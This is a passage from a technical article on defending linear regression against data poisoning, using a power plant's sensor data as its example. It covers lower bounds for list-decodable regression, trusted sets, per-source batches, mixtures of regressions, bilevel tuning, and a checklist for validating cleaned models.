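The main theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues suggests that fast methods can't close most of this gap. It concerns statistical query algorithms, which never look at individual samples. Such an algorithm asks for the average of some bounded function over the data distribution and receives an answer that is accurate to within a tolerance τ. Estimating an average that accurately from real data normally takes about 1/τ² samples. The theorem assumes many inputs, a true vector of length at most 1, and noise no larger than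 α. To get within ¼ of the true vector, any statistical query algorithm must do at least one of the following:

- ask a query with a tolerance of at most d^(−c/√α)/σ, for some constant c
- ask a number of queries that is exponential in a power of d
- return a list whose length is exponential in a power of d

Under the first option, the number of samples grows as a power of d, and that power increases as the share of clean data shrinks.

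In the proof, the true vector can point in any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The attacker chooses the poison so that, at each value of the target, the inputs along the true direction match normal data in mean, variance and higher moments, up to a number of moments proportional to 1/√α. Averages of simple functions of the data are then the same as if the target were independent of the inputs. Only a very high moment would reveal the direction, and estimating one accurately takes an enormous number of samples.

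Many methods are statistical query algorithms, including those based on moments or on the main directions of variation, and local searches such as expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning samples to groups and refitting. TRIM and the partition defence are probably statistical query algorithms too, because least-squares fits, residual cutoffs and gradient steps can all be computed from averages. A defender is therefore unlikely to escape the limit by replacing one of these optimisers with another.

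The class excludes methods that exploit the exact values of individual samples, such as Gaussian elimination (the textbook way to solve simultaneous equations) and LLL (an algorithm for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points). *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) uses LLL to beat similar lower bounds on a clustering problem, but warns that a very small amount of noise would break the method, so it is unlikely to work on sensor data.

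Diakonikolas and colleagues extend their result to low-degree polynomial tests, a second restricted class that researchers use to predict which problems are hard. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) collects cases in which fast algorithms beat such predictions, and some recent exceptions tolerate noise. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) presents a noisy problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm, although the low-degree method predicts exponential time. Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproves the general conjecture that if low-degree tests fail on a symmetric problem with added noise, every fast algorithm fails too. None of these examples is list-decodable regression, but they weaken the case for treating the lower bound as a limit on all fast methods.

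Claims of a fast algorithm still need checking against the limit on accuracy, which applies to every method. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani, 2025) reports a fast method that returns a short list of candidates, with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that an error of about σ/α is unavoidable for lists of that length, so the result can't be right as stated.

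### What extra information can change

Different kinds of outside information help with different limits:

| Information | Groups that could swap roles | Overlap | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small trusted set | identifies the clean group | helps if the set is large enough | chooses from a list but doesn't produce one |
| Poison has the same noise as the clean data | no help | can remove the limit | helps if the poison also follows a few linear relations |
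| The clean relation is smooth | rules out curves that switch between groups | no help with a constant shift | no help with a linear model |
| Which source sent which sample | helps if some sources are more trustworthy | reduces the hidden shift | can remove the limit |

A trusted set is most effective when the candidates are far apart. If two candidate lines are 30 MW apart and the noise is 4.4 MW, a single trusted record identifies the right line with 99.97% probability. In general, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted samples needed to choose among m candidates to grow only logarithmically with m.

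Overlap is harder to resolve because the candidates are close together. To choose correctly 95% of the time between two lines separated by the largest hidden shift, a defender needs about 139 trusted records at a poison ratio of 0.1, 27 at 0.2 and 3 at 0.4. Fewer records are needed at higher ratios because the shift is larger and easier to detect. But with 139 trusted records, the defender could estimate the intercept to within about 0.08σ from those records alone, so the untrusted data would add little.

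Untrusted data are more useful when the model has many inputs. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that a list of candidates can make a trusted set useful even if the set has far fewer samples than the data have dimensions. How best to combine trusted and untrusted data is still an open question.

Knowing the noise distribution helps only if the poisoned values must have the same noise as the clean ones. Statisticians call this mean-shift contamination. An example would be a meter that adds a fixed offset to readings with ordinary scatter. Hiding the largest possible shift requires all the poison to lie on one side of the midpoint, and ordinary scatter would push some of it across. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies normal noise with a known covariance. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation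 with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) reports that for two standard noise distributions, enough data can make the error as small as desired. A defender shouldn't rely on this assumption when an attacker can write directly to the database, because the attacker can then choose any values.

If the poison also follows a small number of well-separated linear relations, computation becomes easier too. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an algorithm for such mixtures that assumes equal-sized groups and normal inputs. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the number of groups than their lower bound for arbitrary poison.

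Knowing which source each record came from helps, because an attacker then has to imitate whole batches of records. Suppose each source sends b records that are either all clean or all poisoned. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise by a factor of √b, and the largest shift that the attacker can hide shrinks by the same factor. With 20% of the sources poisoned and 25 records from each, that shift falls from 0.64σ to 0.13σ. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* that batches can also remove the computing limit. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* that the limit returns when the batches are very small.

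If three contractors send equal amounts of data that follow three different lines, the defender can know which line came from which contractor and still have no reason to trust one over the others. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies a more favourable situation, in which some samples are more likely to be corrupted than others. At the plant, a record of which meters engineers have recently inspected could indicate which samples those are.

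## Repairing the defence and checking its output

If a defence misses some of the poison, the simplest repair is to run it again on the samples it kept. Other repairs need something from outside the dataset, such as verified samples or a record of which source sent each sample.

### Running the defence again

In the three-group example, 60% of the records are clean and sit at 0, 20% are in group A at 1, and 20% are in group B at 2, in units of 30 MW. The partition defence removes only B and returns a model at 0.25. With B gone, a second pass removes all of A and the model reaches 0.

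Another pass takes little computing time, but it can remove clean samples. On the unpoisoned DERMS data, Lin and colleagues' defence removed 4.3% of the clean samples in one pass. Five unnecessary passes at that rate would remove about a fifth of them.

A second pass can't help if the first one excluded the clean data. In the power plant example, the first pass excludes the clean records at 20 °C. The second starts by excluding those at 5 °C and 15 °C too, and it keeps all the poison.

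Running the defence again on the records it excluded can sometimes recover the clean data. Suppose 40% of the records are clean, 30% are poison at 1 and 30% are poison at 2. A defence that rounds its memberships after the first step keeps only the group at 1. A second run, on the excluded records, then separates the clean records from the group at 2, so the defender has one model for each group. The defender needs outside information to tell which of the three models is right.

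### Deciding when to stop

The partition defence excludes some records from every dataset, so its output never shows that the poison is gone. If it rounds its memberships after the first step, it can discard many clean records. With normally distributed noise and no poison, for example, it would keep 68% of the records after one pass, 41% after two and 24% after three.

A defender who knows the normal noise level, perhaps from the meter's specification, can compare each pass with what clean data would produce. When all the data are clean, the defence that rounds early excludes points whose average squared residual is about 2.5 times the noise variance. In the three-group example with noise of 4.4 MW, that average is nearly 40 times the noise variance on the second pass, so the defender should accept the pass. If the ratio on a later pass is close to 2.5, the pass is only trimming noise and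 the defender should discard it. The noise estimate shouldn't come from the kept set, because any poison left there would inflate it.

This rule doesn't protect a minority of the clean data. Suppose a tenth of the clean records come from hours when the plant ran in an unusual but legitimate way and delivered 15 MW more than the weather would suggest. The first pass removes B, the second removes A and the third removes these hours, because with the same noise a pass over clean data that include such a minority scores about 7, well above the stopping level. The final model would then predict 15 MW too little whenever the plant ran that way.

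A defender should try to explain each excluded group before deleting it. The plant's operating log might show whether such a group is poison, which residuals can't do.

### Fitting a mixture of regressions

A mixture of regressions allows more than two groups, each with its own relation between inputs and target. The method jointly estimates these relations and which group each sample belongs to. Group A then no longer has to be grouped with either the clean data or B.

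Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, build such a method from trimming:

1. Choose a share of the data smaller than the smallest group.
2. Start from some model, keep that share of the samples with the smallest residuals, refit, and repeat, as in TRIM.
3. Accept the resulting model if enough samples have residuals close to zero.
4. Remove the samples that it explains and search for the next group from new starting points.

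Their printed pseudocode leaves out the removal in step 4. Anyone who implements it as printed could find the same group again and again.

With a kept set this small, trimming converges on the group nearest to its starting point. If it keeps 15% of the records in the three-group example, starting at 0.4 leads to the clean data, 0.7 to A and 1.8 to B. Starting at the overall mean, 0.6, also leads to A. The defender therefore has to try many starting points, and shouldn't assume that the first model found is the clean one.

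Shen and Sanghavi prove that this search works for normally distributed inputs if the starting points are good enough. It needs roughly as many samples as the number of input variables divided by the smallest group's share of the data, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of groups. They also note that fitting even two groups is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work on every dataset.

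The proof assumes the samples have no ordinary noise. It allows some corrupted samples that belong to no group, but their number must be a small fraction of the smallest group's size. A mixture therefore works well for two faulty meters with fixed offsets, but poorly against an attacker who scatters many poisoned records at random.

The number of groups is hard to choose because it depends on how much data the method may discard. In the three-group example, three groups fit perfectly with nothing discarded, two with 20% discarded, and one with 40% discarded. *Robust Model Selection for Finite Mixture of Regression Models Through Trimming* (2019) discards the least likely samples and subtracts a complexity penalty from the likelihood of the rest, but the defender still has to choose a fixed share of the data to discard.

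A third setting limits how much the scatter may differ between groups. Without a limit, a group can fit a handful of samples almost perfectly and achieve an extremely high likelihood. *Robust estimation of mixtures of regressions with random covariates* (2015) warns that loose limits can lead to such extra groups, while heavy trimming can remove small groups altogether. A defender should vary all three settings and see which groups persist.

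Even with the right number of groups, the defender may need a trusted set to tell which one is clean.

### Choosing a model with a trusted set

Ten trusted samples are often enough to choose between candidate models. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the partition defence returns models at 0.25 and 2. The average of the ten samples will almost certainly be closer to 0.25, so the defender will choose the better model, although it is still 7.5 MW too high.

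The same problem affects list-decodable learning. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* points out that using trusted samples to choose from a list gives a poor estimate if every entry on the list is inaccurate. A defender should therefore also test the chosen model.

The simplest test averages the model's errors on m trusted samples. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error of this average is σ/√m. A shift of Δ equals three standard errors when

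$$m=\left(\frac{3\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.25, this gives 36 samples. Even then, the measured shift falls short of three standard errors half of the time, so a defender who wants a reliable test needs about twice as many:

| Shift relative to the noise | Samples for three standard errors | Samples for a 90% chance of detection | Chance that ten samples reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
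| 1 | 9 | 19 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 74 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 294 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 1,834 | under 1% |

With ten samples, a defender would therefore probably pick the better model but miss that it is still wrong. The power plant is an easier case because its noise is only about 4.4 MW. An error of 7.5 MW is 1.7 times the noise, and seven trusted records give a 90% chance of detecting it.

The samples used to choose the model shouldn't also be used to test it, since the chosen model is the one that happens to fit them best. The test samples should also cover the conditions that matter. A model whose predictions are too high in summer and too low in winter can pass a test of its average error. Testing four seasons separately takes four times as many samples.

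Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found something similar for image classifiers in *SAGE*, where the spread of verified clean images across categories mattered more than their number. They list defences that assume between 100 and 10,000 verified images, and argue that such sets are often impractical because the work of careful checking grows with every image.

### Keeping the trusted set clean

A single mistake in a small trusted set can lead to the wrong model being chosen. If one of ten trusted records comes from group B, the set's average rises by 0.2, and the wrong model at 0.25 will usually look better than the right one at 0. The same mistake among 36 records raises the average by only 0.06.

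Some defences are far more sensitive. Zeng and colleagues tested an image-based detector that relies on 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. A method that learns to weight training samples was more robust. When 20 of its 100 trusted images had wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still above the 70% without a defence.

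Visual inspection isn't a safe way to build a trusted set. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. A power reading 30 MW too high would look just as ordinary, so a defender should verify records with a second, calibrated meter.

Careful checking sometimes uncovers poisoned samples, and Han and colleagues use these as well as the clean ones. Their method decides whether to exclude a training image by comparing it with the verified clean and poisoned images, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. Against three attacks on small photographs, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

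A regression defender could use verified poison in a similar way. If inspection shows that one meter read 30 MW too high, the defender can look for other records with the same offset. That would help find the rest of group A, but not a poison group that nobody has sampled yet.

### Tuning the cleaning on labelled data

A defender can also use a trusted set to tune the defence. The outer level of a bilevel problem adjusts the cleaning so that the resulting model does well on the set's labelled samples.

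Ul Abdeen and colleagues tuned their check on control commands in a power grid this way. The inner level fits their robust linear model to 1,000 unlabelled records, some of them poisoned. The outer level uses the 200 labelled records, a fifth of them attacks, to set the penalty λ and the size of prediction error that triggers an alarm. Each time the method solves the inner problem exactly, it adjusts both settings slightly in the direction that improves detection.

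They compared it with ordinary least squares, whose alarm threshold they tuned on the same 200 records. With 30% of the unlabelled data poisoned, the averages over ten runs were:

| Change to poisoned commands | Change to attacked commands in the test | Robust fit, precision / recall (%) | Least squares, precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 91.1 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 55.6 |
| 100% | 40% | 91.3 / 63.2 | 44.5 / 47.3 |
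| 40% | 100% | 96.5 / 84.7 | 96.4 / 84.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 95.9 / 81.6 | 75.3 / 69.4 |

These scores measure how well attacks were detected after training, not how well poison was removed. The robust fit helped most when the poison was large and the later attacks were small. With only 10% poison, the gap in the second row narrowed, with scores of 92.2 / 61.5 against 78.6 / 54.4.

The published precision and recall don't seem to follow their usual definitions. If they did, the second row, combined with the published accuracies, would imply that attacks made up 38% of the test records for one method and 26% for the other. The figures fit if each is an average of the score for attacks and the score for normal records, and attacks make up about a fifth of the test records. In that case, the robust method in the second row caught only about 26% of the attacks, with almost no false alarms, while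 least squares caught about 5% and raised false alarms on about a tenth of the normal records.

The experiments also don't include a robust fit with a fixed λ, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from tuning λ. Tuning can only produce models that the inner level can fit. In the three-group example with noise of 0.5, the best possible λ makes this kind of robust fit behave like the median of the records, which is about 0.41, worse than the partition defence's 0.25.

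Data hyper-cleaning instead uses clean validation data to tune a weight for each training sample, so it can handle any number of poison groups. *SGHA* (2026) tests it on handwritten digits with up to 99% of the training labels corrupted.

But it usually takes a lot of trusted data. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* (2025) uses 2,000 clean samples to weight 2,000 training samples, and *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) uses 2,000 to weight 8,000.

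When the trusted set is small, the weights can fit its noise. For example, the right weights can move a constant model's prediction to any value between the lowest and highest training targets. The outer level will therefore set the prediction equal to the average target in the trusted set, and the training data will add nothing.

A defender should always compare the cleaned model with one trained on the trusted set alone. If the cleaned model is no better, the cleaning isn't worth doing. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) makes this comparison in a test with 5,000 training and 5,000 validation samples, and keeps another 5,000 samples for tuning the remaining settings.

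### Using the source of each record

Knowing which sensor or user sent each record can make hidden groups easy to see. Suppose each meter in the three-group example supplies 25 records whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each meter's average then has a standard error of 0.1, so meters at neighbouring levels (0, 1 and 2) are ten standard errors apart, although their individual records overlap.

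If every source has many more records than the model has inputs, the defender can fit a separate model to each source and compare the models. The problem is harder when the model has many inputs and each source sends only a few records, but list-decodable regression can still work, even when most sources are bad.

Das and colleagues compare the average gradient of each batch, which measures how the records from one source would change the model. Suppose a share α of the batches is clean and the current model is a distance D from the true one. The clean batches then pull the model in a consistent direction, which adds about αD² to the variation among all the gradients. The gradient of a single clean sample varies by about σ² + D² anyway, so it hides this signal. Averaging over n samples divides that ordinary variation by n, and the signal stands out when

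$$\alpha D^2 \;\gg\; \frac{\sigma^2+D^2}{n}$$

This requires n to be larger than about 1/α. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit a model to all the batches, limiting the influence of large residuals.
2. Find the direction in which the batch gradients vary most.
3. If they vary more than clean batches would, split the batches into clusters, which may overlap, so that at least one cluster is cleaner than before.
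4. Repeat this for every cluster that is still large enough, and return one model for each cluster that no longer varies too much.

The list has at most 4/α² models, and the best one has an error of about σ/√(nα), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 30% of the sources clean (α = 0.3) and 25 records from each (n = 25), the error is roughly 0.4σ. The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and in 1/α, which avoids the lower bounds for samples of unknown origin.

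Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2025 that smaller batches can be enough if the inputs are well behaved. Their method also uses higher moments, which describe the shape of the variation in more detail than the variance does. It estimates a correction to each candidate model, applies it, and repeats.

Each round multiplies the number of candidates, so the method prunes the list by comparing the candidates' errors on the same batches. It keeps a candidate only if, on a large enough share of the batches, that candidate has a lower error than every distant candidate. Two distant candidates can't both have the lower error on the same batch, which limits the list to about 1/α models.

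The method needs many more batches, and their number grows steeply as the batches get smaller. Being able to use smaller batches matters mainly when very few sources are clean. With 30% clean (α = 0.3), 1/α is only about 3, so small batches are hardly a problem.

Batches can also protect honest sources whose data follow a different relation from the majority's. Das and colleagues suggest using a few held-out records from each source to pick the model on the list that fits that source best. A contractor with an unusual but honest plant would then get its own model. A poisoned source would get a poisoned model, but that model needn't affect the other sources.

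Both batch methods assume that the clean sources contain no altered records. An attacker who alters 20% of the records from every meter leaves no clean source. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (2023) studies sources with several genuine relations, but leaves the addition of corrupted batches to future work.

### Checks to run on the result

A defender can run the following checks in order on any residual-based defence, including ones such as BayesClean that need no trusted set:

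1. Compare the cleaned model with the undefended fit, separately for each season or operating condition. If the predictions barely change, there may be little harmful poison, or the defence may have missed it. A large change shows where cleaning matters, but not whether it helped, so the defender should test both models on trusted samples from those conditions. If the undefended model does better, the defence has probably removed clean data or only one of two poison groups that cancelled out.

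2. Vary the assumed poison ratio, or the penalty and number of steps for the partition defence. A stable model over a range of guesses suggests that the defence has removed all the distant poison. If the model settles and then moves again, there may be a second poison group. If it never settles, the poison may lie close to the clean data, or the clean data may not follow a single relation.

3. Restart from other points, including fits to small random groups of records. Large random subsets aren't enough, as TRIM's failure in the power plant example shows. Lin and colleagues likewise blame iTRIM's failure at a ratio of 0.5 on its starting fit to the whole dataset, which leaves large residuals on clean and poisoned samples alike. If different starts lead to different models that each fit many records, the defender should treat them as a list of candidates and choose with trusted samples.

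4. Look for structure in the excluded set by plotting its residuals against the inputs, time and source. A tight group with its own relation could be poison or a genuine operating mode, and the plant's records may show which. If the excluded records are just the two tails of the noise, the last pass was unnecessary. If they are nearly all from one tail, there may be poison on the other side, close enough to pass as clean. The kept set deserves the same plot, since a second hump in its residuals may be a poison group that the defence has missed.

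5. Test the defence on mixed attacks by adding known poison to a copy of the cleaned data. The defender could shift one random tenth of the targets by five times the noise and another tenth by ten or more times, first separately and then together, and measure recall for each group. If the defence finds the nearer group alone but misses it when the further one is present, masking is the problem, and a second pass or a mixture may fix it. If it misses the nearer group even alone, that poison is probably too close for residuals to reveal, and the defender needs trusted samples or information about sources.
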